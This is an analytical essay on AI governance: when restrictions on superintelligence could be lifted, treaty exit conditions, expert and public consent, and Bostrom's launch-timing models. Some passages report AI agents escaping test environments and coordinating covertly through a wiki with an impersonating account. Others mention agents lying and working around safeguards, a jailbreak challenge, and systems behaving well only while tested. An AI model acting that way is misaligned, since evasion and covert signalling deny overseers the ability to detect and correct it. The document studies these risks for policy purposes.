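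While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the risk climbs. After a turning point, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the risk eventually declines. The speed of the decline depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The results match the three paths in the table. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls by a steady percentage each year and survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to one divided by the time elapsed, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a constant level above zero, and catastrophe is again certain. Economists' usual estimates of γ are above 1.

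Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation in which γ is 1.5, the yearly risk today is 0.1%, and the risk begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is then about 65%. The risk eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so more than 90% of the cumulative risk comes after the turning point. A government that declared the danger over as soon as the risk began to fall would still face most of it.

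Thorstad made two main objections to Aschenbrenner's earlier version. The first was that it treated consumption as the source of the risk, although the dangers people worry about most, such as rogue AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. The second was that it assumed societies spend the right amount on safety, although safety is a global public good and each country would prefer others to pay for it. The newer model largely fixes the first problem, since technology now raises the risk directly. The second objection still applies, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results could weaken or reverse if policy is bad enough. In a 2019 forum discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, critics including Carl Shulman made the related point that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they become.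 This fits the AI race better than a model in which one planner trades consumption against safety.

The model also poses a problem for supporters of a permanent ban. If technology stops for good at a level that carries any risk, the yearly risk stays constant and a catastrophe must eventually happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower, but people would face the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

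This is weaker support for fast AI development than it may appear, because the basic result concerns speeding up all technologies together, including protective ones, whereas the AI race speeds up some much more than others. The 2024 paper gives an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while a dangerous technology accelerates. As a result, the cumulative risk goes from finite to infinite, and the chance of survival drops to zero. The paper also stresses that its argument does not count against regulating risky technologies, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in the model.

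On this view, declaring the acute period over would require evidence that societies are spending increasing amounts on safety and that the risk is falling as a result, which wealth alone would not show.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

The danger discussed so far is a state risk, meaning that a catastrophe becomes more likely the longer people stay in a risky situation. An asteroid impact is the standard example, since one is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new situation and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and suggests that AI may be the clearest case of a step risk.

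In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares ongoing and one-off risks to those facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk every day, and it adds up. Surgery carries a larger one-off risk but, if it goes well, leaves the patient much safer. A one-off risk of 10% is about as dangerous as 21 years at 0.5% a year. Bostrom uses such comparisons to work out when to launch superintelligence, and he often favours launching fairly soon.

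AI probably involves both state risk and step risk. Gan treats the danger from a model already in use as state risk, because every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk. A pause removes the step risk while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. If developers then take the same step with no better safety methods, the pause will only have prolonged the state risk.

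If most of the danger comes from steps to new generations of AI, a declaration that the acute period is over must depend on how many dangerous steps remain. One successful transition to superintelligence would end the period only if that system, or the people in charge of it, could make later steps safe. Otherwise the risk accumulates as before, but with each generation of AI instead of each year. Twenty generations that each carry a 1% risk give an 18% chance of catastrophe overall.

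Step risk can also make a low yearly figure misleading. Suppose a moratorium lasts 30 years with a yearly risk of 0.01%, and building superintelligence afterwards would carry a one-off risk of 20%. The total over the 30 years is only 0.3%, and a government might take this as proof that the danger has passed. If it then lifts the moratorium and developers build superintelligence, they take the 20% risk. The forecast used to justify a declaration therefore has to cover what people will do once the restrictions are gone.

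## The view that restrictions should end only when agreed conditions are met

Forecasts of what will happen after a moratorium are hard to trust when they come from people who want it to end. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to agree on the test for lifting restrictions before the pressure to lift them builds. On this view, the acute risk period ends when the agreed conditions hold, and a declaration is the official finding that they do.

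### A one-sentence test and a draft treaty

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is the shortest version of this view. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

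The signatories differ about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists could never honestly reach the required consensus. People who expect researchers to meet the conditions in ten years can sign the same statement as people who expect them never to succeed. This helped bring together a very broad coalition, but it also postpones the argument about ending the restrictions until somebody tries to end them.

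MIRI's draft treaty is more detailed. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of how much computing a run takes. That limit is slightly below what developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable. Its authors leave the exact exit conditions open, but suggest four:

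- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving alignment problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds "with due caution"

Governments could add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

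The track record is the most concrete of these conditions, but it has a weakness that follows from the authors' own account of the danger. They expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. During the halt, the treaty would limit researchers to weaker systems. Ten years of success with those would show that the field had become competent, but not whether its methods would work on the more capable ones.

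The draft treaty makes it harder to loosen restrictions than to keep them. Its Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve any change to the limit unanimously, so either country can block one. The head of the treaty's technical body can change the limit immediately if inaction would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. These rules protect against a premature declaration, but one government could also use them to prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety, for example because it was behind in AI and expected to fall further behind once the race resumed.

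A limit on compute can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could stay within an unchanged limit and build a system that would have taken about 240 times as much compute at the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute, because otherwise the danger could return while every condition for keeping the limit remained formally in force.

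The controls have to stay in place until the conditions are met, so stricter conditions also prolong the controls' drawbacks. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak responded by calling a training ban "an exhaustive surveillance state". Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

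### Finke's comparison of exit conditions

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has made the most systematic study of how to write conditions for ending restrictions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls a condition that loosens an agreement when met a "relaxation condition", and if it ends the agreement altogether, also a "termination condition". He imagines NATO members and China agreeing to cap training compute and then raising the cap in steps. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed defines a state of success that would end it, so negotiators would have little to copy.

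Finke judges each possible condition by four properties. A condition is accurate if it holds only when the risk has fallen enough, even if powerful groups try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it holds and all parties trust the evidence. The other two properties concern whether governments will sign the agreement and stay in it. A condition preserves sovereignty if a state whose own assessment changes still has a plausible way to leave, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have successfully used something similar.

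Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. He thinks less frightened governments would give more weight to the other three properties. The table gives his grades for seven kinds of condition.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
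|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| No relaxation condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

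A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but the date is unrelated to the danger. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the years before then preparing for bigger training runs, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments. A withdrawal clause, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its vital interests, is even less informative about risk. Finke includes it mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

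A condition based on incidents has some appeal because harm from AI is evidence about its danger. Finke cites a database that lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors. But somebody who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose. More importantly, a lack of incidents under the restrictions is poor evidence that AI would be safe without them. The "high" grade for verifiability also seems generous because, as Finke notes, people may disagree about whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

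Creating a single global AI project would ease the race between companies and let its members spend more on safety. It would be obvious whether the project existed, but its members would still have to decide when to build more powerful systems, so they would face the same question of when to end restrictions. If the agreement required a particular country to join the project before the restrictions could end, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

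Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that reduces the risk, including alignment research and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks and economic upheaval. He ranks it best of his seven conditions because it is the only one he grades high for accuracy. But he does not recommend any particular measure of preparedness, and says that none of those he sketches would be enough alone. He recommends instead that the parties first impose the restrictions with a time limit, then create an organization to propose the conditions while the restrictions are in force.

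### Why an accurate test is hard to verify

No condition in Finke's table gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability. The things that make AI safer, such as a better understanding of how models work, are matters of degree, and experts can reasonably disagree about them. To get a clear yes or no, negotiators have to replace them with something they can count, which can change without the danger changing. AI companies would have a large financial interest in meeting the condition, so they would work directly on whatever was counted.

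Finke illustrates this with a practical test in which researchers paid people to look for a "jailbreak", an input that makes a model produce harmful material despite its safeguards. The testers spent about 3,000 hours in total, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions, though many succeeded with some. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several participants got past the safeguards on all the questions within five days. If a treaty had required a model to survive the first exercise, compliance would have been easy to verify, but passing would not have shown that the model was secure.

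The trade-off also applies to formal proof. Finke discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and then prove that they satisfy safety requirements. A computer could check the proof, but somebody would still have to decide what the requirements are and whether they cover everything that could go wrong. A state could verify beyond doubt that a system met its specification, even if the specification missed the main danger. Finke also notes that many developers regard provably safe AI as out of reach.

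Another possibility is to require researchers to explain a model's outputs completely in terms of the concepts it uses internally. This would be close to what people want to know, but Finke says that no one has turned it into an agreed test. Inspectors could apply other tests now, though these would be less meaningful.

### Expert consensus as the test

Both the Statement and the MIRI draft rely on scientific consensus, which leaves the difficult judgement to people who know the subject. But someone must choose which scientists to ask and what to ask them, and these choices can determine whether there is a "broad scientific consensus". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task, so the other 62% must have put the chance lower.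 That survey would already have satisfied a treaty that defined consensus as a majority of researchers putting the risk below 10%, but it would have fallen far short if the treaty had required nine in ten to put the risk below 1%.

Finke considers giving the decision to a council of AI safety experts. Governments could ask the council to estimate an overall probability, such as the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. They could then end the agreement once it no longer made a substantial difference to that probability. (Finke's text reverses the comparison, presumably by mistake.) This is the right quantity to estimate, but states might refuse to be bound by the answer, since they may be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment than about rogue AI.

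Alternatively, the council could judge narrower questions. Finke suggests a list of technical problems whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. It would be much easier to verify that these problems had been solved. But whoever writes the list would have to guess now which problems matter, and recent events suggest that they could also badly misjudge how soon somebody will solve them.

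Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. A list of exit conditions that looked like decades of work might therefore be completed in a few years, with AI doing much of the work. This would be good news if the problems were well chosen, but if they were poor proxies for safety, the restrictions would end very early. A condition that requires a track record lasting years, like the one in the MIRI draft, is harder to meet quickly.

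Todd also compared how well different groups had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most, as did the public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This complicates the choice of experts, because the group with the best recent record also stands to gain most from lifting restrictions. Most forecasters did, however, correctly expect little effect on employment and GDP by now, and being good at predicting what AI can do does not show that someone can judge whether it is safe. Still, a council that underestimates progress could certify safeguards for systems that developers will surpass within months.

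Finke would like companies to help by expanding the conditions they already set for releasing a model until those conditions are strong enough to justify ending an international agreement. The companies' technical knowledge would be useful in drafting them. The Irish Times (2026) objected in a September editorial that the industry cannot set its own rules, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

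Experts may also never agree, or may agree too late. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now holds that post at Resolution, a research nonprofit. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He chose the figure to show that several fundamental disputes remain open, and does not claim it is precise. He wants a pause now because he does not expect anyone to settle those disputes before it is too late to change course. In an interview with Tom Reed of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, recorded in June 2026, Irving predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Evidence from today's models may not settle what will happen after that shift.

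Irving's argument has different implications for ending restrictions depending on what happens while the experts disagree. Without a moratorium, development continues in the meantime, so waiting for consensus could be fatal. If a moratorium is in place and only consensus can lift it, the restrictions remain until the experts agree. That guards against a premature declaration but could make a late one very likely, particularly if the only decisive evidence would come from building the forbidden systems.

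Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, is more hopeful. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she accepts that science is slow by design. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, and scientists took roughly eighty more years to reach a consensus. AI also changes faster than people can study it. The evaluation group METR found in a randomized trial that AI tools from early 2025 slowed programmers down slightly. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants avoided tasks they might have to do without AI.

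Cotra thinks that consensus could form as fast as AI advances, because researchers now have plenty to study, including thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. She hopes for a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards, which would mean agreeing that there is a danger. Agreement that the danger has gone is harder to reach. A clear case of deception can persuade a sceptic that a system is unsafe, but even after a hundred cases of good behaviour, people can still suspect that the system behaves differently when the stakes are higher.

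### Public consent as the test

The Statement's requirement of public buy-in covers matters that scientists have no special authority to decide. The accompanying explanation, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. Even a perfectly controllable superintelligence might put most people out of work or make its owners extraordinarily powerful. One signatory explains in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

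The institute published a US poll with the Statement. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes beyond the result, because people who did not choose the status quo could be undecided or could want regulated companies to keep racing.

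A poll like this can give politicians a reason to impose restrictions, and it counts against the claim that the public has already accepted the risk. It is much weaker evidence about when to lift them. The 64% agreed to wait for scientists, so a scientific announcement could lead many of them to support going ahead even if the scientists were wrong. In that case, the Statement's two conditions would protect less than two independent checks. The poll also covers only Americans, although a failure could kill people everywhere. Finke finds public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data from most other countries are sparse.

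Public opinion can also shift in either direction while the danger stays the same. People might tire of restrictions after some uneventful years, or refuse a safe technology because of an unrelated scandal. This is a reason to treat consent as a separate requirement, as the Statement does, and never as a substitute for evidence of safety. To make consent a condition in a treaty, governments would need to specify who votes, in which countries, and on what proposal. Asking "Do you support lifting the limit to this level, under these safeguards?" would be more useful than asking whether people like AI.

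In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) does not think that involving the public is very dangerous, though some people who work on AI risk worry that it could have wild and unpredictable results. She also thinks that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive restrictions, so she would worry less about a public that erred towards caution.

### Systems that nobody should ever build

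Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability, which would make an exit test unnecessary for those kinds of AI. Finke takes this to mean that an agreement should contain no relaxation condition. Aguirre's institute nevertheless organized the Statement, whose prohibition is conditional. The two positions are compatible until the conditions are met, and a supporter of a permanent ban loses nothing by asking for a temporary one first.

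A treaty without an exit clause is legally possible, and the United Nations Charter is an example. But states would not be bound forever come what may. Under the general law of treaties, the parties can end any agreement if they all consent. A party may sometimes also leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances, and Finke thinks the likeliest case would be a non-member with a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. He grades the arrangement medium for accuracy because unanimous consent would probably reflect a real fall in risk, but the ban could also outlast the danger. (His table gives it medium for precedent, while his text says low.)

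A permanent ban removes the need to decide when superintelligence is safe, but the acute risk period would not end as soon as the treaty took effect. As with any ban, people would first need evidence that the parties were complying and that the ban would last.

A permanent restriction is easier to defend when its target is narrow. Finke suggests that governments might one day restrict dangerous capabilities directly, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help or to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. A restriction that accurately described the danger would need no conditions for relaxing it, because it would never apply to a system without the dangerous capability. Nobody can yet define such capabilities well enough to stop developers from evading the definition, and governments would disagree about which ones are too valuable to give up. Limits on compute are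 much easier to check, but they need conditions for ending because they also restrict systems that may be harmless.

Even a temporary halt could become permanent by accident. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would destroy the investment boom behind AI, which would be difficult to restart. Grace thinks the risk of a very long delay is low, because people who expect great benefits from the technology are unlikely to forget about it.

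## The view that waiting too long is the greater mistake

Exit conditions like those in the Statement on Superintelligence mainly protect against lifting restrictions too early. Some writers worry more about lifting them too late. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that there is an acute risk period to end. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he also counts the people who will die of other causes while humanity waits for it.

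### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so they accept that it could bring enormous change. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

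Their economic argument is that inventions spread slowly. A new capability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, reorganized their work and dealt with regulators. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan offered software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. It is unclear how much their users have gained.

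In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that slow diffusion does not hold back attackers, who can use AI without reorganizing a company. To counter misuse, they prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and it worked at least partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the leading systems within months.

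Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A moratorium would do at least the first two. If they are right, any delay in repealing such a measure is too long, because to stop a few bad actors, it cuts the public off from useful tools from its first day.

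### How this view fared in 2026

Some of the year's events support this view. Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, notes that Mozilla used the Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and that the fixes have permanently closed them to attackers. A month after Mythos appeared, TechCentral reported that fears of a surge in hacking looked overstated. At the end of October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, still saw no major damage from that autumn's hacks. He attributed this to security testers having carried out most of the important ones, and thought the world was "on borrowed time".

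Incidents in which AI agents cause the trouble themselves are harder to reconcile with this view. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, dislikes the word "rogue" but counts three major cases of agents getting out of their test environments. In one, OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board. They made some edits from an account that imitated an administrator's name by replacing a Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike. OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before the public did. Resilience depends on defenders hearing about new threats in time, and in this case they did not.

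Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop. His September note says that even if AI does every task people can specify, people will still do the loosely defined work between tasks, which gives them chances to check what is happening. A fully closed loop could remove those chances. Narayanan thinks regulators should target the closed loop, which he considers a better target than compute. He doubts that the loop would necessarily produce superintelligence, because he thinks the bottlenecks lie outside the AI companies.

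On Narayanan's view, the acute period has not begun, but it could begin when people drop out of the loop. He points out that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's own figures still stood at 0%, but Christiano's forecast allows for it within months. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and asks for tools to slow it down. Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of superintelligence combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about speed and scale. Much of the disagreement with Narayanan is about the second claim. A government that agreed with him would still need to watch for people dropping out of the loop before it dismantled its safeguards.

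Newport (2026) is more dismissive, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that it may be impossible, and that the companies are "many, many key technical innovations away". He may be right, but Todd checked forecasts of AI progress and found that recent judgements of how far off advances are have a poor record.

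### The case for launching despite the danger

Bostrom begins his paper with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching lengthens the average life when

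(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The formula also averages across people in a way many would reject. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. By the same inequality, a launch certain to kill 96 of every 100 people would then be justified if the other four lived for 1,400 years. In a later version of the model, he allows for caution about gambling with one's own life, which lengthens the best waiting times but leaves the general pattern in place.

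Governments can also wait for safer AI, so Bostrom next asks how long a delay is worthwhile. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once. The table shows the waits it produces, and its last row gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

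| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| *Risk at which to launch* | *69%* | *19%* | *3.4%* | *1%* |

If a launch carries a 20% risk that shrinks by 10% a year, waiting one year makes it about two percentage points safer. During that year 2.5% of people die, but a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is also about two points. Because the gain and loss nearly cancel, the best wait is only eight months. When safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths, and when it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Long waits are best when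 the risk is high and falls at a moderate or slow pace.

The 2.5% is a simplification that overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Using this death rate in the formula, with some allowance for today's population growing older, lengthens the eight-month wait to nearly a decade. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year also lengthens the wait, from eight months to 2.6 years.

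None of these launch dates marks the end of the acute risk period as most people would understand it. Someone who follows the formula might launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone, because any further delay would do the people now alive more harm than good. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom expects older people to have more reason to favour an early launch, but Haggstrom, at 58, fears that the race to superintelligence will prevent him from reaching 65.

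### A short pause, late in the process

Safety research probably does not advance at a steady rate, so Bostrom adds a model with several phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI pace. After that, only slow, fundamental work remains.

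In this model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Sometimes it is also best to speed up the earlier phase to reach the productive months sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on the burst of progress actually happening, and on somebody being able to pause when it does. Bostrom says that the leading developer's advantage is only a small number of months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an international slowdown lasting many years. He was answering Amodei, who had written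 the day before that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and partly because of its benefits. (Reuters' *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) had described the heads of leading AI companies as calling for a pause in September.)

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption that people know how dangerous the system is. The decision-maker starts by treating seven possible risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. A system with a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test.

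Such tests are good at identifying clearly terrible systems but not at finer distinctions. If the system stayed the same between tests, one with an 80% risk would pass five in a row only about once in 3,000 times. A system with a 20% risk would pass all five a third of the time, and one with a 10% risk would do so 59% of the time. Five passes are therefore strong evidence against the worst case, but the risk could still be too high to call the system safe. The model also rests on the assumption that a dangerous system cannot recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

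Even with these crude tests, following a rule is better than fixing a launch date. The rule is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results, which may be the hardest part under commercial pressure.

### When future generations count

Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his analysis. In the preface to the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyse the question from their side too, but put it off for later work that "might never get done". In the online discussion of the paper, a defender of this approach described the interests of existing people as one component of a fuller ethics, worth studying separately. This component is real, since governments do mostly serve people who are already alive.

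The answer changes greatly if the long-run survival of humanity matters most. A delay of some decades is then a tiny part of the future, and the main danger of waiting is that another catastrophe ends humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives the rule that waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional increase each year in the chance of a successful launch exceeds that year's risk of destruction from other causes. For example, if another year of work would raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a proportional increase of 2.5%, the year is worth waiting unless humanity faces more than a 2.5% risk of destruction from other causes in that time.

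The next table applies both standards to the same cases. The first column of waits uses Bostrom's formula, and the other two use Binder's rule with different background risks.

| Risk if launched today, and how fast it shrinks | Only people alive now count | Humanity's survival counts, background risk 0.1% a year | Humanity's survival counts, background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, shrinking 10% a year | Launch now | 16 years | Launch now |
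| 20%, shrinking 10% a year | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 20%, shrinking 50% a year | 2.6 years | 7 years | 3.8 years |
| 50%, shrinking 1% a year | Launch now | 170 years | 3 months |

Counting future generations favours a long wait only when the world is fairly safe in the meantime, so the case for waiting depends heavily on how well a halt works. The background risk includes war, engineered pandemics, existing AI and secret projects. A halt that leaves a 1% yearly risk should be far shorter than one that leaves 0.1%.

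Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors would accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques might sometimes increase the danger. For example, if a new technique cut the risk of launching from 30% to 15%, a developer thinking only of people alive today might go ahead, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was around 1%.

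### What an overdue declaration would cost

In Bostrom's account, the greatest harm from delay is medical. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each unnecessary year of delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. That is an upper estimate, because treatments take time to reach people. Bostrom notes that medical advances from AI just short of AGI would have to go through clinical trials and then spread around the world. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, the benefits of superintelligence would probably arrive slowly too, and delay would do less harm than Bostrom's model implies.

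Waiting also does less harm if medicine improves during the halt. Bostrom imagines that people become confident the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without AGI. Launching AGI in 50 years might then make sense, since most people could expect to live that long, and no more people would die during the wait than would now die during a delay of less than ten years. This is a good reason to exempt narrow medical AI from a moratorium if governments can do so safely.

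A second danger is political, because governments would need strong powers of control to enforce a pause, and Bostrom fears that this could move the world in a totalitarian direction. If only one country imposes the pause and exempts national security, AI work may shift to the military, with less openness and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power. An international ban without such exemptions might avoid that problem, but governments would have to enforce it everywhere. Declaring the acute period over too late would leave these powers in place after they were no longer justified.

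Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Badly designed rules may produce paperwork instead of safety, and work may move to less careful developers. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are, and he grants that campaigning for a pause could also bring more money for safety research. But people who want a slowdown share some of the concern. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* warned that a bad implementation can make things worse.

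The remaining drawback is that nobody may dare to end the halt. If chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development is frozen, they create an overhang, and AI capabilities could jump as soon as the restrictions end. That gives officials a sound reason to wait another year, but the overhang grows in the meantime. A halt that also restricts chips and research, as the MIRI draft would, reduces this problem but requires wider controls.

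Bostrom describes two further ways in which a temporary halt could go on indefinitely. The first is procrastination, in which a government keeps putting off the launch, much as a swimmer who has decided to swim still hesitates at the edge of cold water. The second could occur without any inconsistency if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged. Each group would personally gain from waiting a few more decades, and the group that replaced it would have the same reason to wait. This could happen even if Grace is right that people will not forget the benefits of AI, because each group could remember them and still prefer to leave the launch to its successors.

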